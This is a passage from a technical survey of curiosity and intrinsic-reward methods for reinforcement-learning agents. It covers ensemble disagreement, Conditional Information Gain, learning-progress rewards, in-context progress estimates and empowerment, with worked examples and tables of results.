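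In B, half the members predict (1, 0) for the lamp and half predict (0, 1). Each prediction lies at a squared distance of ½ from their average, (½, ½). In C, every member predicts a probability of 1/16 for every picture, so their disagreement is zero. It is zero even if the latent state includes the pictures, in which case state gain was 4 bits at every step.

### Paying once for the same gap

The reward in room B falls to zero because the predictors train on the result of the first press, but they don't train during an imagined rollout. An agent that imagines pressing the button 15 times may therefore expect a reward of ½ for every press, or 7.5 in total, although it would learn everything from the first real press. A plan that repeatedly tests the same uncertain transition looks as good as one that tests 15 different ones.

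Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, propose a reward that takes account of this, which they call Conditional Information Gain. It starts from the information that a whole rollout would give about the unknown rules $W$. By the chain rule for mutual information, this total is a sum over the steps:

$$I(W; z_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(W; z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Each term counts only what step $t$ adds to the steps before it. Joseph and colleagues approximate these terms with the ensemble that Plan2Explore uses. At each step $t$ of the rollout, let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between the $k$-th prediction and the average prediction. For every pair of steps $j$ and $t$, compute

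$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)}$$

where $M$ is the number of predictors. This table of numbers is called a kernel. Its diagonal entries $K_{tt}$ are the ordinary disagreement at each step. The other entries are large when the same predictors deviate in the same directions at both steps, which suggests that both steps test the same gap in the model.

The method then adds a noise term $c$ to every diagonal entry and takes the logarithm of the determinant of the result, $\tilde K$. The noise term estimates the ordinary prediction error that remains in the latent. To split this logarithm into a reward for each step, the method computes the Cholesky factorization $\tilde K = LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal. The reward for step $t$ is $2\log L_{tt}$.

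Suppose that at the first step of a two-step rollout, three predictors give 5, 2 and 2 for one number in the latent and match on the rest. The average is 3 and the deviations are 2, −1 and −1, so the disagreement is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. Let the noise term be 1.

If the second step tests the same gap, the deviations are the same again and all four entries of the kernel are 2. Adding the noise term gives

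$$\tilde K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{3} & 0 \\ 2/\sqrt{3} & \sqrt{5/3} \end{pmatrix}$$

The reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the first step and $\log(5/3) \approx 0.51$ for the second. If at the second step the predictors instead disagree by the same amount about a different number in the latent, the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the reward is 1.10 for both steps. Ordinary disagreement would give a reward of 2 for each step in both cases.

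| Second step | Ordinary disagreement, total | Conditional Information Gain, total |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the same gap again | 4 | $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ |
| Tests a different gap | 4 | $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ |

Testing the same gap again still earns something because one noisy observation doesn't settle the matter. The general formula shows the subtraction directly:

$$r_t = \log\!\big(K_{tt} + c - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}\big)$$

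Here $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel entries that link step $t$ to earlier steps, and $\tilde K_{<t}$ is the part of $\tilde K$ for those earlier steps only. In the example, the subtracted amount is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$, which leaves $3 - \tfrac{4}{3} = \tfrac{5}{3}$.

The kernel also avoids a limit of small ensembles. Five predictors represent only five hypotheses, so finding out which one is right yields at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. In a latent with hundreds of numbers, a single observation may be enough to identify the right predictor, and a reward that strictly measured this information would then be zero for the rest of the rollout. In matrix terms, the deviations of $M$ predictors from their average span at most $M-1$ directions, or four for an ensemble of five.

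Joseph and colleagues avoid this by summing the products over all the numbers in the latent, as the dot product above does, instead of keeping a separate entry for every pair of numbers. The reward can then distinguish all 15 steps of a rollout. However, the result is no longer a strict bound on information gain, and the ensemble still contains only five hypotheses.

### Twelve tasks, five of them noisy

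Joseph and colleagues compared their reward with six others on an earlier version of Dreamer, using five runs per task. The agents received no task reward. The researchers counted how often the agents happened to solve the task in three sets of gridworlds, and measured how many places or configurations they reached in four continuous-control environments. Five of the seven environments also had a noisy version, in which one of the agent's actions randomly changed some colours. For example, the action "drop" recoloured the floor in two of the gridworlds.

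Among the competing rewards, APT rewards latent states that are far from their nearest neighbours, and E3B rewards states that are new within the current episode. Another competitor multiplies the E3B reward by Plan2Explore's disagreement. The table shows which rewards did best.

| Environment | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | Conditional Information Gain, with about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore | Conditional Information Gain |
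| Corridor with a locked door | Conditional Information Gain and APT, about level | Conditional Information Gain |
| Maze with blocked doors and hidden keys | APT, with about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain | Conditional Information Gain |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | Conditional Information Gain | Conditional Information Gain |
| Three cubes on a table | Conditional Information Gain | not tested |
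| Nine buttons that switch their neighbours | Conditional Information Gain, APT and ICM, about level | E3B multiplied by disagreement |
| Table with buttons, a drawer, a window and a block | Plan2Explore and random network distillation reached everything sooner | not tested |

Across all twelve tasks, Conditional Information Gain had the highest combined score, and its confidence interval didn't overlap with that of any other method. Its advantage over Plan2Explore was largest on tasks where consecutive steps tend to test the same thing, as when a robot keeps moving its arm without touching a cube. There was no advantage on the table with the drawer, which most methods explored quickly. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the combination of E3B and disagreement did better on the button puzzle with noise than without it.

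In the noisy gridworlds, every method except Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore fell to almost no successes. This is good evidence that disagreement resists noise that the agent can trigger. The results don't quite support Joseph and colleagues' stronger claim that both methods are "immune to the distractor by construction", because Plan2Explore covered less ground in the maze with the four-legged robot when the walls changed colour. This could be because disagreement about random colours fades only as the predictors train, or because a world model that has to represent those colours may learn other things less well. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

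They tested the parts of the reward only in the noise-free robot maze. When they kept a separate entry for every pair of numbers in the latent, coverage stopped growing early in training, as expected from the argument about four directions. Without the subtraction for earlier steps, the agent learned more slowly but steadily. Removing the noise term as well made no clear difference. Late in training, the subtraction removed 10% to 25% of the disagreement at the steps where the predictors disagreed most.

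### Learning to drive from disagreement

InDRiVE, Khanzada and Kwon's driving agent for the CARLA simulator, applies the Plan2Explore reward to a DreamerV3 model. The stochastic part of the model's latent state has 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. Eight predictors each estimate the probability of every value, and the reward is the variance of these 1,024 probabilities across the predictors. Because the probabilities describe a whole distribution, this reward can reflect uncertainty about the half-bright lamp that the variance of predicted brightness does not.

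Disagreement had a clearer advantage in avoiding collisions than in the lane-following test described earlier. The curious agents again trained for 10,000 steps with a task reward, and the success rates in the new town, averaged over four routes, were:

| Agent | Collision avoidance in the new town |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | 94.8% |
| Random network distillation | 88.8% |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 88.4% |
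| ICM | 85.0% |

In the town where all the agents had trained, Dreamer followed lanes perfectly and the disagreement agent succeeded on 97.6% of drives. Exploration without a task therefore slightly reduced performance on a familiar task in the training town but improved it in the new town.

The result for collisions depends on the set-up. Khanzada and Kwon published an earlier version of the study in March 2025, in which Dreamer avoided collisions better than InDRiVE in both towns, with 98% against 83% in the new town. That version used different actions and an extra penalty for sharp steering. Its lane-following comparison is unreliable because the success rates listed for Dreamer are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for InDRiVE before fine-tuning.

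The driving tests also provide little evidence about the effects of noise. The agents received images in which each pixel showed only the type of object it belonged to, such as road or vehicle, so flickering lights, moving shadows and most other visual distractions never reached the world model.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Predictors that agree may still be wrong, and the reward does not distinguish agreement based on evidence from agreement by chance. Suppose three predictors have no data about the buttons in room B, and each predicts one of the two possible wirings at random. The probability that all three agree is 1/4, and with five predictors it is 1/16. If they all agree, the agent gets no reward for pressing a button and may leave without learning the wiring.

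In practice, the predictors usually share an architecture, an encoder and most of their training data, so their predictions aren't independent and they tend to generalize to new situations in similar ways.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured how this affects a world model that controls a simulated robot pushing a block. The model uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder, and three predictors estimate the next latent from the last three frames. To measure errors in physical units, they trained a separate network to estimate the block's position from the latent.

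They then made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push. This motion was unfamiliar to the predictors, and the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous value, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous value. Unfamiliar lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its previous value.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about the block's motion. Even on the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. The predictors barely used the motion, which was the only sign that the floor had changed. In their training data, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so a single frame and the action were nearly enough to predict what came next. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more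 varied ensemble wouldn't help, because predictors can't disagree about information that none of them uses.

Predictors settle on an average for anything they can't learn to predict, whether it is random or only beyond their abilities. Their disagreement then fades, which protects the agent from noise but also steers it away from things that are merely hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys follow the laws of physics, but their exact movements are very hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors could play with them forever. An agent rewarded for disagreement will lose interest in the keys, and also in a slippery floor if its predictors ignore motion, although a better model could learn how things slide.

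The block experiment is limited as evidence about exploration because it covered one task, trained the three predictors for only about 5% of the original model's steps, and had no agent that used the disagreement as a reward. An exploring agent would also have trained on the slippery floor after reaching it, and its predictors might then have started to use the motion. Still, the experiment shows that low disagreement isn't evidence of a good model.

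Khan and Šiljak also tested disagreement over longer predictions, which matters for agents that plan in imagination. For predictions one step ahead on the normal floor, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56, so disagreement was a fair guide to which predictions were bad. By the fifteenth imagined step, which is about the length of the rollouts that Plan2Explore's successors use, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. An agent may therefore plan a long route towards disagreement that is only weakly related to its model's errors.

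### Rare noise

In the example with the random pixel, disagreement faded quickly because every frame gave the predictors more evidence about the average. Disagreement can last too long when a random event is rare but large, because the predictors get much less evidence about it.

Suppose a screen shows 0 on nearly every frame, but one frame in 1,000, chosen at random, is a flash with the value 100. Until the first flash, all the predictors output 0, so their disagreement is zero. Now suppose 1,000 frames have been collected, including one flash, and each predictor trains on its own resample of them. About 37% of resamples leave out the flash, and some include it more than once. Three predictors might train on zero, one and two copies of the flash, and so predict 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The variance of these predictions is 0.01, compared with about 0.00025 for the black-and-white pixel after the same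 number of frames. The variance for the flash falls to that level only after about 40,000 frames.

Some of this reward is justified, since the agent doesn't know the average well after one flash. But the agent may spend thousands of steps improving an estimate that has no other use. If the predictors all train on the same data, as they do in Conditional Information Gain, the resampling calculation doesn't apply, and how long their predictions differ depends on their starting weights and the details of training.

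The closest experimental evidence comes from the 50-state chain, where Shyam and colleagues turned the leftmost state into a trap with random transitions. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The trap was small, and the agent returned to it often enough to learn its transition probabilities. An agent in a large environment wouldn't encounter a rare event often enough to do the same.

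## Rewarding learning progress and subtracting noise

An ensemble uses several predictors to separate what an agent could learn from what is random. An agent with only one predictor has to remove the random part of its prediction error some other way. For the random black-and-white pixel, the error settles at 0.25, so a reward of "error minus 0.25" would then average zero. It is hard to find the right number to subtract for every state and action, or to design a reward that doesn't need one.

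### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues have one network predict both a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each number $s_i$ in the next observation. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, with a weight $\eta$:

$$r = \sum_i (s_i - \mu_i)^2 - \eta \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

The network learns both outputs by minimizing

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \lambda \log \sigma_i^2\right]$$

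The first term penalizes errors less where the network predicts a large variance, and the second penalizes large variances. If the average squared error on some number is $v$, the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2 = v/\lambda$. With $\lambda = \eta = 1$, the predicted variance at this minimum cancels the average squared error.

In the MiniGrid test with the noisy "done" action, these agents explored almost as well as they did without noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also gave Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. With this noise, their reward did better than pixel prediction error, inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation and ensemble disagreement. They suggest that ensemble disagreement, which had worked in MiniGrid, failed here because the noise contained too many different images. Without the noise, inverse-dynamics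 features and random network distillation did better than their reward.

The results depend heavily on the settings. In MiniGrid, agents with $\lambda = 0.1$ found 92 new states with the noise and 100 without it. With $\lambda = 1$, where the noise should cancel according to the calculation above, they found 5 with the noise and 85 without it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that MiniGrid's sparse observations make the network less likely to predict variance. Clipping may also contribute, because they set negative rewards to zero in this test. A random frame with more error than predicted then earns a reward, and one with less earns zero instead of a negative reward that would offset it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 makes the predicted variance ten times the average error, so few random frames earn a reward.

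A more basic problem is that the network's predicted variance doesn't separate errors due to noise from errors due to ignorance. Before the first press in room B, an accurate forecast of the lamp has a mean of (½, ½) and a total variance of ½, which is also its expected squared error. Subtracting the variance leaves a reward of zero, although the agent has 1 bit to learn. The method rewards something new only while the predicted variance is still below the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory.

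### Explaining the noise in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating the amount of noise. It gives the example of someone who bets that a hidden die will show 6, and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards a person who knows the rules can infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which made the loss certain. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't infer this, and still has something to learn from betting.

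Their method turns this into a reward with three networks:

1. A generator looks at the state $x$, the action $a$ and the outcome $x'$, and produces a vector $z$.
2. A reconstructor $f$ tries to produce the outcome from $x$, $a$ and $z$.
3. A critic estimates how strongly $z$ depends on $x$ and $a$.

The reward adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for that dependence, with $\lambda$ now setting the balance between them:

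$$r = \frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert x' - f(x,a,z)\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z \mid x,a)}{p(z)}$$

Without the penalty, $z$ could copy the outcome, and the reward would vanish everywhere. The penalty still lets $z$ store the picture on the random television in room C, because that picture doesn't depend on what the agent does. In room D the picture depends on the button, so the reconstructor has to learn what the buttons do. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero on every transition the agent visits, if the networks can represent the environment and training finds the best solution.

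BYOL-Hindsight adds hindsight to BYOL-Explore. In a small maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, while BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. Both agents also played Montezuma's Revenge with no game score as a reward. With "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. These comparisons used three runs each, and a broader test on ten Atari games used only one run per game.

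### From error to improvement

An agent can also be rewarded when its prediction error falls, regardless of the error's size, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equated interestingness with the steepness of the learning curve.

The simplest version compares the model before and after one training step. Write $e_t(\theta)$ for the error that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on the transition at time $t$. Then

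$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

Suppose an agent can practise with a new tool or watch a television that shows random images. Its prediction error halves each time it practises with the tool but stays the same when it watches the television.

| Visit | Error with tool | Progress with tool | Error on television | Progress on television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
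| 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its error would switch to the television after one visit to the tool, while an agent rewarded for progress would stay with the tool until its error had almost stopped falling. As long as the error never rises, the second agent's total reward from the tool can't exceed the initial error of 16.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Real errors on a television are never quite flat. The method of Hou and colleagues, Learning Progress Monitoring, therefore replaces one of the two errors with an average. It uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error network $g$, which predicts how wrong the previous version of that model would have been:

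1. The agent acts, and the method computes the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. The reward is the error network's estimate for this observation and action, minus that logarithm.
3. The method stores the transition for the dynamics model, and the error in a short queue for the error network.
4. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train. The queue contains errors from before this update, so the error network learns how the old model performed.

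$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the errors. In the example above, the tool would yield a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on each visit after an update for as long as its error kept halving. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 would give the same reward as a fall from 16 to 8, so the agent may keep improving predictions that are already good.

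Hou and colleagues relate the reward to information gain about the model's parameters. Under a simplified model with independent Gaussian noise, they prove that the reward is at least a constant times the gain, and that the reward is zero exactly when the gain is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't show that a larger reward always means a larger gain. They also show that if a single earlier model replaces the average, the reward can be negative even when the gain is positive.

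In the test with handwritten digits, the rewards for the predictable and the random transition both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The variance-subtracting method took about 400 steps and gave a higher reward to the random transition until then.

Hou and colleagues also built a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the agents that visited the most places (1,276) used a method that rewards reaching places far in time from those already visited in the episode.

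In a version of the car-in-the-valley task, one action froze the car and produced a random observation. The table shows the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, with the spread over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |
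| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped the least when noise was added, partly because it was lower to begin with. The ensemble was clearly better without noise, and Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over it in the noisy version is well within the variation between runs.

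In Atari games, the method scored best in four of six comparisons. Noise that the agent could trigger lowered the method's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and barely changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took about 50 million. These results are good evidence that the method resists noise, but weaker evidence that it explores better when there is no noise.

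### Curiosity-Critic and the error floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, object that one-step progress considers only the latest transition. A training step that improves one prediction may spoil others. They start instead from the improvement over everything the agent has experienced so far:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \le t} \big[e_{t'}(\theta_t) - e_{t'}(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

Computing this would mean testing the model on its whole history after every step. But when the rewards from a whole run are added up without discounting, most terms cancel. A transition contributes its error now minus its error one step later, then that error minus the next one, and so on, which leaves only the first error minus the last:

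$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1})\big]$$

Each step can therefore earn the current error minus the error that the finished model will make on the same transition. For pure noise that final error is a floor which no training can lower. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so a second network, the critic, estimates the floor:

1. The world model makes its prediction, and the method records the error.
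2. The world model trains on what happened.
3. The method measures the updated model's error on the same transition, and trains the critic to predict this number from the state and action.
4. The critic gives its estimate of the floor.
5. The reward is the error from step 1 minus that estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model because it only has to learn how hard an outcome is to predict, not the outcome itself.

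The experiment uses a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels, which the world model has to predict from the cell's position. Cells in the left half have fixed pictures, so the model can learn them. In the right half, the picture is random on every visit, which puts the error floor at $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. The agent starts in the right half, next to the boundary. The table gives the world model's error after 35,000 steps, averaged over the learnable cells and five runs, and the share of its time the agent spent in those cells late in training.

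| How the agent explored | Final error | Late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | 0% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Random actions | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, floor kept in a lookup table | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
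| Curiosity-Critic, floor estimated by a network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Current error minus the true floor | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

Curiosity-Critic performed nearly as well as an agent given the true floor. It brought the error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress. One-step progress did worse than random actions, though random actions are unusually effective in a grid without walls, where the learnable half begins one step away.

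The last column doesn't fully explain the errors. The visit-count agent spent less time among the noisy cells than the random agent but had more than twice the error, although Bhaskara and Wang say it learned poorly because it spent too long there. The lookup-table agent finished second among the methods without inside knowledge, even though it spent only a third of its late steps in the learnable half. The order of visits may matter too, since each step trains the shared network on the latest picture alone, and a noisy picture can undo earlier learning.

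The comparison leaves out ensemble disagreement and Learning Progress Monitoring, so it doesn't show which noise-resistant reward is best. Bhaskara and Wang also haven't tested the method beyond this grid.

### Where progress misleads

Learning progress is usually a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose a model's average error falls from 10.0 to 9.9 between two visits, while individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it takes 800 such pairs to bring the standard error of the average difference down to 0.1, the size of the improvement. Replacing one of the errors with a good average, as Learning Progress Monitoring does, cuts the number of comparisons needed to 400.

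One-step progress avoids some of this variation by testing both models on the same outcome, but the updated model has just trained on that outcome. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for the random pixel, and each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest frame. After a white frame, the prediction is 0.55, and the error on that frame has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent receives a reward of 0.05, although the model is no better at predicting the next frame. If a black frame follows, the prediction moves back down and the agent receives another reward. As long as the step size stays fixed, the agent keeps receiving about 0.05 per frame for watching the television.

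Curiosity-Critic doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because its critic learns from the same post-update errors. A critic that kept up perfectly with the world model would give the same average reward as one-step progress, with less random variation. The advantage in the grid must therefore come from the averaging, from the critic's generalization between similar cells, and from its lag behind the model. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids the problem by testing the current model on an observation it hasn't trained on yet.

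Slow starts cause the opposite mistake, making a learnable skill look like noise. If the error on a skill runs 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 1, the first three training steps show no progress, just as with a noisy television. Similarly, in the grid, the critic's estimate of the error floor for the learnable cells rose during about the first 500 steps, because the world model's errors there were still large, and fell only as the model improved.

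The method corrects itself in only one direction, although Bhaskara and Wang describe it as self-correcting. If the critic's floor is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and the critic gets more data. If the floor is too high, the reward is near zero and gives the agent no incentive to return and collect the data that would correct it. In the grid, the agent took a random action 30% of the time, which would have helped it to return. Learning Progress Monitoring can give a negative reward for entering a surprising new place if its error network predicts errors as small as those in familiar places. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the reward rose sharply when the agent reached a new region.

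An agent can also earn progress reward by relearning what its model has forgotten. Suppose a model is too small to fit two machines at once. Training on one machine lowers the model's error there from 8 to 2 but returns its error on the other to 8. An agent that alternates between the machines earns a one-step progress reward of 6 on every visit, indefinitely. Curiosity-Critic's practical reward is also 6 if its critic has learned the post-update error of 2.

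The full sum over the agent's history still has this loophole. It subtracts the loss on the other machine, but every visit also adds another copy of the same transition to the history. Over five visits the rewards are 6, 0, 6, 0 and 6, a total of 18, although the model is no better at the end than after the first visit. Counting each distinct transition once, on a fixed list, would give a reward of 6 on the first visit and 0 afterwards, but the agent would need that list before it had explored.

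### Progress in the four rooms

None of these estimation problems arises in the four rooms if the agent updates its probabilities exactly. Progress there is how much learning from an outcome raises the log probability that the model assigns to it.

| Reward | Room A (known buttons) | Room B (unknown wiring) | Room C (random television) | Room D (television with remote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
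| Surprisal minus the true floor | 0 bits | 1 bit at the first press, then 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Squared error minus total predicted variance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In B, the first press raises the probability of the observed result from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. In C, the probability of each picture is 1/16 before and after the press, so the gain is 0 bits.

With the faulty lamp, progress and information gain differ. The first press raises the probability of the favoured wiring to 3/4, so the model now assigns the same result a probability of ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.625. Progress is $\log_2(0.625/0.5) \approx 0.32$ bits, but the press revealed only 0.19 bits about the wiring. Testing a model on the result it has just learned from overstates the information gain, even when the learning is perfect.

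### Sequence models that learn in context

Measuring learning progress normally requires a training step for every comparison. Large sequence models can avoid this through in-context learning. After pretraining on many environments, such a model can make better predictions in a new one as its record of the episode grows, although its weights stay fixed. Comparing its predictions with and without one observation in the record should then show what the model learned from that observation.

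Elmoznino and colleagues studied how closely such rewards match information gain about an environment's rules. They propose one that hides the observation $s_t$ from the record and adds up how much worse the model predicts everything that follows:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{record}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{record without } s_t)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's probability and $T$ is the length of the episode. For the first press with the faulty lamp, this reward averages 0.05 bits if one more press follows, and 0.16 bits if ten do. It approaches the true gain of 0.19 bits from below as the episode gets longer, while ordinary learning progress overestimates the gain at 0.32 bits.

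Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever outcomes depend only on the action and the rules, not on the previous state. On average, their reward never exceeds the information gain, and ordinary learning progress never falls below it. Their reward converges to the information gain in long episodes. Learning progress also converges to it as the agent accumulates experience, but by then the gain is close to zero.

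In this setting, a frozen model can also compute ordinary learning progress. The method adds the new observation to the record, then estimates how likely the same result would be if the action were repeated. If outcomes depend on the previous state, this estimate applies to a different transition, because the state has changed.

The new reward has a different problem in such environments, which is that it rewards the agent for observing random outcomes even when they reveal nothing about the rules. For example, suppose the agent already knows how the television that holds each random picture for ten steps works. Hiding a new picture would still lower the probability of the next observation from 1 to 1/16, so the agent receives 4 bits of reward each time the picture changes. It is rewarded in the same way for observing where it has slipped on ice.

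Elmoznino and colleagues show that any reward computed from finitely many of the model's probabilities for observations in the episode will, on average, differ from the information gain in some environment with random, state-dependent transitions. They prove this by constructing two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs. A formula can avoid this mismatch only with infinitely long episodes and an infinite gap between the observation and the predictions used to judge it.

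The theorem rules out exact agreement in every environment but does not establish how large the bias is in any particular one. It applies to frozen models that the method can query only for predictions, so it does not cover Learning Progress Monitoring, which retrains its model.

The experiments covered only the favourable setting. In the noisy function-estimation task, agents trained on either progress reward did as well as those trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate. In the noisy version of Alchemy, the new reward did best. The sequence model had learned from episodes of random actions, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that it may predict less accurately on a trained agent's more purposeful episodes. For navigation or robotics, where each state depends on the last, they offer no reward that they consider both practical and unbiased.

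### Sampling and curiosity in language-model agents

Developers increasingly describe agents built on language models as curious. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these agents merely vary their outputs. Developers can make word choice more random by raising the temperature, generate many answers and keep the best, search a tree of possible reasoning steps, or retrieve documents. These techniques change what the model produces or reads, but not its mapping from text to next-word probabilities.

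In the four rooms, a higher temperature would make an agent press more varied buttons in A as readily as in B. A curious agent would go to B, because only there would a press improve its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve because of what it observes during the current task.
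3. It chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement remains after the observations have left the context, which is the text the model can currently read.

They add that open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. They criticize training methods that give a "curiosity" bonus for answers the model finds improbable. Such a bonus measures the variety of the model's own output and is unrelated to what the agent has learned about its environment.

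Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning, which already improves a model's predictions during a task, can meet the first two conditions. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent seek informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the text that produced it is gone. They claim that different prompts or sampling can't fix either problem.

That claim seems too strong for the third condition. WorldLLM, one of their own positive examples, keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions using rewards computed from their predictions, all without changing the language model's weights. What most agents lack is therefore a procedure that scores predictions and acts on the scores, which developers can build around a fixed model. The fourth condition is more a matter of definition. An agent that always ran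 the most informative experiment but kept its conclusions only in its context would fail it, even though it gained information about the environment's rules.

WorldLLM also shows how hard learning progress is to measure. Its learning-progress reward did worse than plain prediction error. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to problems with estimating progress.

They suggest tests that don't require looking inside an agent. To check the third condition, a tester would offer the agent actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears when the intrinsic reward is switched off. To check the fourth, the tester would clear the context but keep the agent's stored memory, and see whether the agent still predicts as accurately.

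## Empowerment: rewarding influence over future latent states

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a state where its actions make a difference, whereas the rewards described so far depend on what the agent doesn't yet know. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — an Introduction*, call it a complement to curiosity, not a competitor. It isn't meant to make an agent explore. If an agent has a lot of influence where it is, empowerment gives it no reason to learn more, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

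### The capacity of a channel from actions to states

In an agent with a latent world model, the channel whose capacity defines empowerment runs from actions to later latent states:

$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \max_{\omega}\, I(A; Z' \mid z) = \max_{\omega}\,\big[H(Z' \mid z) - H(Z' \mid A, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the current latent state, $A$ is an action or a sequence of $n$ actions, $Z'$ is the latent state afterwards, and $\omega$ is a probability distribution over $A$. The entropy $H(Z' \mid z)$ is large when the agent can bring about many different states. $H(Z' \mid A, z)$ is the randomness left in the outcome once the action is known, and subtracting it removes the variation the agent doesn't control.

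On solid ground, each of the agent's four moves leads to a different cell, so empowerment is 2 bits. On ice, moves chosen at random still spread the agent evenly over four cells, so the entropy of its next position is also 2 bits, but 1.5 of those bits come from sliding. Subtracting them leaves an empowerment of 0.5 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore prefers solid ground, while one that maximizes surprisal prefers the ice.

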